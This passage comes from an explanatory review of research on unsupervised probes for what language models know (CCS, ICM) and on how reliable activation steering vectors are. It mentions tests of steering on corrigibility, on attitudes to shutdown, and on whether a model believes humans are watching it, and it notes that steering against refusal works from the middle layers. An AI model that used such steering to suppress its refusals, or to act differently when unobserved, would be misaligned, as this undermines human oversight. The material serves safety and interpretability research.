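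Canavan and colleagues later tried the method on mathematics problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, and accuracy hardly improved. One plausible explanation is that the professor gives a different number each time. Telling whether that number matches the first solution requires comparing two parts of the prompt, and a match may not divide the activations into neat groups the way a repeated word does.

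### CCS without random starts

Schouten and Bloem addressed a more practical weakness in November 2025. On some datasets, the accuracy of CCS depends heavily on the random weights it starts from, and their analysis of its loss suggested a way around this. Because a probe can satisfy the consistency loss just by picking a direction with little variation, they proposed measuring consistency relative to variation. With $X$ and $Y$ again standing for the scores of the two halves, one version of their method finds the direction that minimises this ratio:

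$$R = \frac{E[(X + Y)^2]}{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}$$

$R$ is 0 if the scores are always opposite, 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are always equal. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves $R$ unchanged, so a direction can't do well just by having small scores. Another version uses the numerator minus the denominator, which is $2E[XY]$. This is essentially the consistency term of VINC-S on its own.

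Both versions are eigenproblems, a standard type of problem in linear algebra whose solution is a ranked list of directions. The answer is the same every time. The percentages below are for Llama 2 7B at the answer word, with 30 random starts for CCS:

| Dataset | CCS, worst to best start | CCS, median | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 94–94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
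| IMDb reviews | 86–88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI (inference) | 49–90 | 86 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 51–68 | 55 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE (inference) | 46–61 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The new methods match CCS where CCS is stable. Where its accuracy varies from run to run, they score between its worst and best runs, so they remove the variation without raising accuracy.

The ranked list is more informative than a single probe. Each direction has an eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly it contrasts the two halves. One eigenvalue is much larger than the rest for Amazon reviews, while two stand out for COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem read the COPA examples with the most extreme scores on the top direction and found that it tracked whether the answer described something good or bad. The second direction predicted the correct answer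 with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

This partly carries out Burns's plan to collect the candidate features and choose among them. Several large eigenvalues indicate, without any labels, that a dataset contains more than one contrast. However, someone still had to read the examples to recognise sentiment, and use the labels to confirm that the second direction followed the correct answer. A single large eigenvalue would not show that the feature is truth either. If a dataset contained only questions on which experts and the public agree, the experts' beliefs and the public's beliefs would produce the same contrast.

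Schouten and Bloem saw the ability of CCS to find features besides truth as a possible advantage, and didn't present their method as a way to prevent it. They used the eigenproblem to study how Llama 2 represents truth and negation together.

### Finetuning on labels that predict each other

The larger attempt to return to Burns's goal dropped probes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a dataset and then finetuned the model on its own labels. Burns was a coauthor, and most of the team worked at Anthropic. They acknowledged that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency, so they also required what they called mutual predictability.

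A set of labels is mutually predictable if the model can guess each one after seeing all the others. Suppose a model reads 100 solutions to mathematics problems, with every correct one marked "True" and every incorrect one "False". It can work out the rule and predict the label of the next solution. If the labels are random, there is no rule to work out. The algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest value of:

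$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gives to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked "True". Without the $I(D)$ term, the algorithm could give every example the same label, which is very easy to predict.

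There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search proceeds in small steps. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, has the model label it given the other labeled examples, repairs any contradictions and recalculates $U$. It keeps every change that raises $U$. To escape early mistakes, it also keeps some changes that lower $U$. A change that lowers $U$ by $d$ is kept with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls. A drop of 5 is therefore accepted 61% of the time at the start and 8% of the time once $T$ is 2.

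The results were far better than those of CCS, even though CCS had the benefit of its best layer. The figures are percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 models:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Finetuning on people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
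| Choosing the better assistant reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdworkers' labels) |

The method also worked on a task that people are bad at. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it identified the man's post 79.7% of the time, against about 60% for human annotators. In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used unsupervised labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

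Mutual predictability rules out labellings that follow no pattern the model can detect, which the CCS loss does not. But it doesn't favour truth over other detectable patterns, so it may not pick out the model's own knowledge. For example, a model given 100 examples labelled according to Alice's opinion can also predict the next label. Wen and colleagues tested a case in which the intended pattern isn't prominent. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, told the model only to judge which was better, and got results no better than guessing. They concluded that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is already salient to the model.

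*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. It argues that the supervision comes from pretraining, and that a pretrained model's estimate of which labels fit together is a good guide when labelled data is scarce. The paper proves that, within a certain class of methods, using this estimate optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a conceptual argument of this kind, but this one supports the claim that the methods find accurate labels, not that they find what the model itself knows.

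*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training alone is enough to ensure honesty. It proves that a training strategy with no preference among robustly capable agents cannot guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so methods that usually work remain possible. It also does not cover strategies that prefer some capable agents to others.

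Part of ICM's success may also come from easy benchmarks. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested simpler methods that don't use mutual predictability. One was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples and is then prompted with those labels as worked examples in the next round. Another made the model's initial guesses logically consistent and finetuned on them. For GSM8K and Alpaca, the consistent guesses alone were almost as good as correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that matching a small set of correct labels on such datasets is not very hard. With the full training sets, correct labels gained about ten more points, while the simpler methods mostly gained nothing.

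They also found label leakage in TruthfulQA, where the consistency rule grouped the answers to each question by their correct labels. If a model identified one plainly false answer in a group, the rule marked the others false as well. As with the balanced datasets of CCS, the data preparation gave an unsupervised method information about the correct answers.

ICM was difficult to reproduce. Using the official code on Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues found that label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without labels could not have known when to stop. They confirmed with the original authors that their settings were the same, and other researchers told them of similar problems. A probe inspired by mutual predictability did about as well as CCS.

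### Three challenges and two hopes

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, an overlapping team, stress-tested unsupervised methods and easy-to-hard methods, which are trained on labeled simple questions and then applied to difficult ones. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no further training.

The distractors described earlier were the first of the study's three challenges. The professor's endorsement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two.

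The next challenge was unbalanced training data, which matters for detecting rare misbehaviour. Results on mathematics solutions only partly matched the calculation that predicts CCS will do poorly on such data. Training only on correct solutions made CCS and PCA much worse, as expected. But both did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions than when trained on balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

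A more realistic dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model because it never used the unbalanced data. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues attributed some of the low scores, even on balanced data, to salient features such as answer length.

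For the remaining challenge, the team mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions intermediate scores. They measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from the mathematics:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\text{mathematics})}{\text{Var}(\text{both together})}$$

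If the mathematics scores are evenly split between 1 and −1 and every opinion scores 0, the measure is 0.5/0.5, or 100%. If the opinions are also evenly split between 1 and −1, it is 0.5/1, or 50%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that did well on the mathematics. CCS had learned to distinguish mathematics questions from political ones. Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The researchers acknowledged that this mixture of questions was unrealistic.

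They then tried two ideas for improving the results. The first was to combine the approaches, for example by training a single probe to minimise the CCS loss on hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on easy ones. The second was to collect an ensemble of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and have them vote, in the hope that at least one tracked the truth. The votes could depend on agreement with the rest of the ensemble or, to use both ideas, on performance on the easy labelled questions. This last variant is close to Burns's proposal for choosing between candidate features, with easy labels used to make the choice.

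When the prompt was about whether political statements were factually correct, only ensembles of PCA directions tracked correctness more than political stance. But on the news comments, they still detected toxicity when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Neither idea worked reliably across the three challenges.

The study did not test ICM, the most successful of the repairs. It included no methods that finetune the model, and in place of ICM it used bootstrapped prompts, a related method that needs less compute. On the standard benchmarks, those prompts often produced labels about as accurate as ICM's, so ICM may well share their weaknesses, but none of these studies had tested it on the harder datasets.

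## Measuring steering one input at a time

Most of the early evidence for steering vectors consisted of averages. Panickssery and colleagues reported the probability of an answer averaged over 50 questions, which can rise even when steering backfires on many of them. In July 2024, Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured the effect of CAA on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that year, was the first to analyse how much the effect varies between inputs.

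### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues tested two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 datasets. Most of the datasets came from a collection in which a language model had written 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 traits, including religious and political views, personality, and attitudes to being shut down. Every question offers two options, labelled (A) and (B), one of which shows the trait. In many datasets the options are "Yes" and "No". For each model, they computed each vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

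They measured behaviour with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If $y_+$ is the letter of the option that shows the trait and $y_-$ the other letter, the measure is:

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

When $m$ is zero, the model finds the two answers equally likely. Each increase of 1 in $m$ multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues preferred $m$ to the probabilities used in the CAA paper because it should respond more linearly to changes in the activations.

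They recorded $m$ at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope is:

$$s = \frac{\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda)}{\sum_\lambda \lambda^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda)$$

The slope can describe a single input or the average over a dataset, and the slope of the average equals the average of the slopes. Suppose a vector has a slope of +2 on half the inputs in a dataset and −1 on the other half:

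| Strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Second half | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The vector in the last row pushes half the inputs the wrong way, but a weak vector that works, with a slope of 0.5 on every input, would produce exactly the same row. Averaging probabilities hides this too. At strength 1, the probability of the trait answer rises from 50% to 88% in the first half of the inputs and falls from 50% to 27% in the second, so the average rises to about 58%.

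### Inputs that move the wrong way

For every behaviour Tan and colleagues tested, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. They called inputs with negative slopes anti-steerable, and these made up almost half the inputs in several of the 40 datasets.

The shape of the distribution varied by dataset. On a dataset about accepting a change to a neutral new goal, most slopes clustered around one high value. On a dataset about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, they formed two clusters far from the median, much like the two halves of the table. Datasets with low median steerability tended to have two such clusters, and in some of them one cluster was negative. A vector with a median near zero can therefore still have strong effects in both directions.

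Some behaviours had so little steerability that Tan and colleagues called them unsteerable. They offered three possible reasons: the datasets may be too small or too low in quality, the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or what people regard as one behaviour may be several in the model.

Steering at the wrong layer would be a simpler explanation for Tan and colleagues' results, but it is unlikely. They used layer 13 of Llama and layer 21 of Qwen throughout because the best layer was nearly the same for many datasets. When they repeated the search on the datasets with the worst results, the best layer was the same for almost all of them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the best layers depend heavily on the concept, and warns that testing every concept at one layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong vector exists at another. That warning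 is fair for studies that don't repeat the search.

### Bias towards a letter or a word

Tan and colleagues suspected that some vectors encoded features of the multiple-choice format as well as the behaviour. They split each dataset by whether the trait answer was A or B and, where it applied, "Yes" or "No". Steerability often differed greatly between the groups, though it would have been equal if the format made no difference. The neutral-goal dataset was easier to steer when the trait answer was B, and one about whether the model knows it is a language model was easier when the answer was A. Across datasets, steering was generally easier when the trait answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", but neither letter was consistently easier.

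An idealised case shows how this can produce anti-steerable inputs. Say that a vector raises the logit difference by 0.5 in favour of the behaviour and by 1.5 in favour of the letter B, per unit of strength. The slopes are then:

$$\text{trait answer is B: } 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{trait answer is A: } 0.5 - 1.5 = -1$$

These are the two halves of the earlier table. All of the anti-steerable inputs have A as their trait answer, and the vector mostly changes which letter the model picks.

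Tan and colleagues called this steerability bias, to distinguish it from language models' tendency to prefer one option wherever it appears. A fixed preference for option A adds the same amount to the logit difference at every steering strength, so it doesn't affect the slope. Correcting a model's answers for that preference therefore doesn't remove steerability bias.

Balancing the training data did not remove the bias either. The researchers had randomised the letters and words so that each stood for the trait equally often. In principle this should cancel the letter's effect, because half of the activation differences contain A minus B and the other half B minus A. They didn't establish why a bias remained. In some datasets the letter and the word explained much of the variation in slopes, but in others most of it was unexplained, and the researchers thought other similar biases were likely.

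### Carrying a vector over to new prompts

All of these results are in-distribution, meaning that the test questions resembled those used to build the vector. To test vectors out-of-distribution, Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts. For a dataset about whether the model believes people are watching it, one instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans", and another stated the opposite. In two tests, they built the vector from ordinary prompts and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they built the vector with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it with a user message that did the opposite.

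Vectors that worked in-distribution often also worked out-of-distribution. The Spearman correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution steerability was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so the datasets with the most effective vectors in one setting tended to have the most effective ones in the other. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it doesn't measure how much of the effect remains. If every vector lost half its effect, the correlation would still be 1. On average, steerability was somewhat lower out-of-distribution, particularly for Qwen, and for several concepts the vectors failed under reasonable changes to the prompt.

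The paper concludes that steering vectors often generalise well but not perfectly, so saying "steering does not generalise" overstates its findings. Anti-steerable inputs are arguably a more serious problem for the method, since they are just like the inputs that produced the vector.

Tan and colleagues also looked for what makes a vector carry over to a new setting. They divided the steerability of an imported vector by that of a vector built in the new setting, so a ratio of 1 means the imported vector steers as well as the local one. For example, if the imported vector has a slope of 1.2 and the local one has a slope of 1.5, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings, although the correlations were weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. They considered this a problem because people usually want to steer a model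 towards something it doesn't normally do.

The datasets also ranked similarly in the two models, with a correlation of 0.77 in-distribution and 0.59 out-of-distribution. An appendix adds Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b, and the correlations were high for every pair of the four models. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. Since each behaviour had only one dataset, low steerability could mean either that the behaviour itself is hard to steer or that the questions generated for it don't produce a good vector.

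The main experiments tested just one steering method on two models, both now a few years old, and used only multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues justified the format by citing earlier findings that steering effects on multiple-choice answers usually match those on free text, and they left other formats to future work. A bias towards the letter B can hardly matter in text without lettered options, so the share of anti-steerable inputs may differ there.

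### Seven ways to build the same vector

If the questions were at fault, better training prompts might help. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. They varied whether the prompt already contained the answer letter (as in CAA), whether it included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. This gave seven usable combinations out of eight, because with none of the three there is no contrast between the positive and negative prompts.

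All seven types of vector shifted behaviour in the intended direction on average, but all were unreliable and none was clearly best. Braun and colleagues used a slightly different definition of anti-steerable, counting an input if adding the vector once, at strength 1, lowered the logit difference. About a third of all inputs met this definition, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. Depending on the prompt type, the share was between 29% and 43% overall, and between 9.5% and 22.5% even in the six most steerable datasets.

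Braun and colleagues compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types were surprisingly different, with similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the same experiments, also compares effects on single inputs. At this level, the effects of different prompt types were much less alike, and some were negatively correlated. An input that is anti-steerable with one vector may therefore respond normally to another vector for the same behaviour. Overall reliability seems to depend on the dataset, but the vector partly determines which inputs fail.

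### Whether the activation differences agree

A CAA vector is the average of many activation differences, one for each pair of answers. Braun and colleagues suspected that steering fails when these differences point in different directions. They measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each difference $\Delta_i$ and the steering vector $v$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

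For example, two datasets might each contain two pairs, where the first number of every activation represents the behaviour and the second represents something irrelevant. The differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the first dataset, and (1, 3) and (1, −3) in the second. Both average to (1, 0), so the steering vectors are identical. But the agreement is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, in the first dataset and only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, in the second, where the vector describes neither pair well.

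Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun's thesis reports that these correlations are statistically significant. It also measures disagreement by dividing the typical length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. Differences that disagree partly cancel when averaged, which makes the vector shorter and the ratio larger. In the example, the ratios are 1.41 and 3.16. In the real data, they were near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the ratio would equal one divided by the agreement, so these figures correspond to agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25, compared with about 0.06 for 250 random directions. The differences within any one dataset had fairly similar lengths, so Braun attributed the unreliability to inconsistent direction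 rather than size.

Their other measure was how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun and colleagues projected all the activations onto the line through the average positive activation and the average negative one, and calculated the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two groups along the line, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 2/0.5 = 4, and about 2% of activations are on the wrong side of the midpoint, assuming the groups are bell-shaped. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, $d'$ is 1 and about 31% are on the wrong side. Steering was more effective and more reliable for datasets with a higher $d'$.

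Braun's explanation is that CAA can only add the same vector to every activation. This is enough if the model represents the behaviour and its opposite as two tight clusters, because the same shift then moves any point from one cluster to the other, but not if the required shift depends on the input. On this view, the failures reflect the limits of a linear approximation, and a method that can apply different shifts to different activations might do better.

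The explanation is plausible, but the thesis's own results complicate it. Prompts with instructions or worked examples produced activation differences that agreed much more closely with one another, yet the resulting vectors were no more reliable. Perhaps an instruction that appears in every prompt makes the differences more alike without making them represent the behaviour better. Agreement helps predict which datasets will be steerable, but raising it doesn't seem to improve steering.

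Classifiers trained on the activations also separated the two groups almost completely, even in datasets with low steerability. The model may represent these behaviours clearly, but not along the steering vector. Alternatively, with only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, the classifiers could have memorised the two groups, as CCS probes can. The thesis cautions that all its evidence is correlational, and that a coherent representation of the behaviour may cause both high agreement and good steering.

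### The same measures on newer models

These studies used one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the test on six newer ones with 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They computed the agreement measure and a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations:

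$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\text{total variance}_+ + \text{total variance}_-}$$

A vector of length 3 with a total variance of 9 in each group gives 9/18, or 0.5. If the vector were half as long, the ratio would fall to 0.125. The correlations with steerability, calculated over every combination of dataset and layer, were as follows:

| Model | Agreement | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
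| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

A squared correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction explains, so agreement explains between 40% and 67% of the variation in steerability. The relationship remained when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for layer or dataset. Braun and colleagues' finding was therefore not specific to Llama 2.

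Part of the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability may come from the vector's length, though, which affects both. CAA adds the vector at its natural length, so a longer vector pushes further per unit of strength. The share of anti-steerable inputs is a better test because lengthening a vector doesn't change which way it pushes. Braun and colleagues found that their measures predicted this share, but Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only average steerability.

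To find out why the measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations from a known behaviour direction plus random irrelevant features. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction, but only weakly with the number of irrelevant features active at once. This fits the idea that steering fails when the averaging doesn't recover the right direction. But the simulation assumes that such a direction exists, which is in doubt for real behaviours.

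### Whether the output layer can read the concept

A steering vector also has to affect the model's output, and a direction that separates two groups perfectly might not. In April 2026, Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed a predictor based on this idea. It uses the logit lens, an existing technique that takes the activations from an intermediate layer and passes them straight to the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for the next token. The measure is the share of prompts for which the correct token then gets the highest score:

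$$A_{\text{lin}} = \frac{\text{prompts with the correct token ranked first}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

For example, one set of 180 prompts asks for a continent, with "Europe" or "Asia" as the answer. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, the correct token ranked first for about 74 of them, so $A_{\text{lin}}$ is about 0.41. Steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.198. For another set, which asks whether something is ancient or modern, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero at every layer, and steering had no effect.

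Across 23 or 24 such concepts, the Spearman correlation between the best $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. When Billa kept only concepts with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 or more on three of the models but fell to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. In an earlier comparison of tasks that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. $A_{\text{lin}}$ therefore predicts steering best for concepts tested in a uniform way, but the behaviours people want to steer are seldom tested that way.

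Odd and even numbers were an exception. $A_{\text{lin}}$ was 0.27 on Gemma, but steering had almost no effect. When the steering vector was put through the model's final step, more than 10,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd". Billa also lists gender as a failure, saying the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4, but the detailed results for Gemma show one of the larger effects for gender, 0.151.

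On Gemma, a supervised linear probe identified the target answer with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. This supports Li and colleagues' earlier point that an accurate probe may have found a direction the model doesn't use. In one demonstration, Billa built a vector to replace London with Paris. Applying it at Gemma's middle layer left the completion of "Big Ben is located in" unchanged, but applying it at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

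This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' choice of layer 13 out of 32 for Llama. Billa's main tests concern facts and word meanings with one-token answers, while theirs concern attitudes. In a separate test, Billa also found that steering against refusal worked from the middle layers onwards. But $A_{\text{lin}}$ cannot yet explain why corrigibility is easier to steer than, say, a preference for immediate rewards, because those behaviours have no single correct token. Billa only sketches how to extend the measure to them.

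### Predicting the outcome for a single input

Agreement, separation and $A_{\text{lin}}$ all predict how well steering works on average for a dataset or a concept. Someone steering a deployed model would also want to know whether steering will backfire on the next input. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that activation differences cannot fully predict this.

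They start from the premise that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. The difference between the model's current state and one that expresses the target concept is then a sum of several concept directions, and different directions can add up to the same sum. Suppose the difference is (2, 0). The target concept could be (1, 1) and the other concept (1, −1), or the reverse. A steering vector of (2, 0.5) points in roughly the right direction but deviates slightly upwards. That deviation favours the target in the first case and the other concept in the second. The measured difference and the steering vector are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict which concept the deviation will favour.

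Gao and colleagues tested their account on 100 concepts and several models, and found the structure it predicts. They doubt that separability predicts steering in general, and cite Bas and Novak's *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), in which the two did not always go together. In that paper, success depended on the kind of behaviour. Steered models scored 90.8 for personality traits but only 51.4 for imitating public figures. The later results on six models show that separability does predict average steerability for CAA on multiple-choice questions, but the objection still applies to other methods, other behaviours and single inputs.

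More information becomes available once the model starts to answer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let a steered model write up to six tokens and compared its activations with those of the unsteered model on the same text. A classifier used these comparisons to predict whether a language model judge would find that the full answer showed too little of the concept, was steered successfully, or was steered so strongly that it no longer addressed the prompt coherently. The team collected 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts.

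They scored the classifier with macro-F1, which combines false positives and misses for each outcome, then averages over the three outcomes. If the classifier predicts 100 successes, 70 of them correctly, and there are 100 real successes, its F1 for success is 0.7. With vectors computed as a difference of averages, the macro-F1 was about 0.80 for concepts in the training data and 0.72 for new ones. These results don't refute Gao and colleagues, because the classifier uses the model's reaction to the vector on that particular input. The classifier helps choose a steering strength without generating every answer in full, but it is wrong fairly often and can only give a warning after steering has begun.

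Fan and colleagues found that the right steering strength varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell as more answers became incoherent. Averaged over all the strengths they tried, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Standard strengths had no meaningful effect on about a quarter of its prompts. A strength of 8 moved the logit difference on nearly all of them, but often made the model's answers incoherent or off-topic.

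## Steering tested in free text and against simpler methods

Tan et al. and Braun et al. measured steering with multiple-choice questions. In practice, people want full answers that show the intended behaviour, make sense and address the question. They can also just ask for the behaviour in the prompt instead of steering. From mid-2024, several groups tested steering vectors on free text, measured how the vectors affect the rest of a model's output, and compared them with prompting and finetuning.

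### From multiple choice to free text

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave Llama 2 7B Chat a system prompt telling the model never to let users change it. They then added the CAA vector for corrigibility at twice its natural length and asked the model to authorise a more formal tone. When the question listed options (A) and (B), the model picked (A) and authorised the change. When they removed only the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". The example shows that the two formats can give different results, but with one sampled answer per format, it doesn't show how often. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found that steering did affect free text when GPT-4 graded it.

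A single answer can also hide a real effect. With a vector for short-term thinking, the model completed "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the" with "latter option", meaning it would wait a year for a better car. But "immediate" had been just as likely as "latter", with a probability of 0.39 each. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

Pres and colleagues concluded that an evaluation of steering should have four properties. It should use open-ended text, take account of the model's probabilities as well as the sampled words, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include an informative baseline such as the unsteered model. They built a test along these lines with 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it, and they measured how steering changed the likelihood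 of each. The table shows the quarter of the continuations on which the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the behaviour. The figures are changes in rescaled log-likelihood, and the last column is the sum of the other two:

| Method and aim | Rise for matching text | Fall for opposing text | Gap widens by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, more truthful | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
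| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| CAA, more corrigible | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| CAA, more short-term thinking | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CAA, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Li and colleagues' method worked as intended. The CAA vectors for corrigibility and short-term thinking made the matching text slightly less likely, and the gap widened only because the likelihood of the opposing text fell more. Pres and colleagues concluded that CAA works less well than earlier reports suggested. But the model never writes an answer in their test, and Llama 2 might never produce the sentences that GPT-4 wrote. The researchers acknowledged that the test therefore doesn't fully meet their own requirement of open-ended text.

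### Vectors that suit only some tasks

A steering method can also look better than it is because its inventors tested it on tasks that suit it. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods on the same tasks, mainly with Llama 2 7B Chat. The first method, function vectors, uses the average outputs of the 20 attention heads that matter most when a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. The second, in-context vectors, is closer to CAA. It computes a vector from differences between activations for contrasting examples and adds it at every layer.

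Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four tasks with an exact answer: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising a word. On capitalisation, function vectors raised accuracy from 28.8% to 97.1%. In-context vectors reached 66.5%, but only after the researchers changed the format of the examples. With the original format, accuracy was 25.9%, slightly below the unsteered model.

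In-context vectors did better than function vectors at the two tasks that required a change of tone, making toxic text harmless and turning complaints positive. On complaints, function vectors made replies less positive. In one set of runs, they lowered the share of positive replies from 23.8% to 15.4%, while in-context vectors raised it to 86.5%. But in-context vectors also made the text much more repetitive, and some replies were almost empty. Formatting the examples differently kept the text more fluent but weakened the steering somewhat.

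Part of the difference between the methods may come from their settings. Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors but not of the function vectors; their attempts to tune the latter produced incoherent text. Adding the function vectors at two middle layers instead of one earlier layer improved performance on the two tone tasks by up to 21%. Still, neither method worked well on both kinds of task with the settings its inventors had recommended.

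### The cost to ordinary answers

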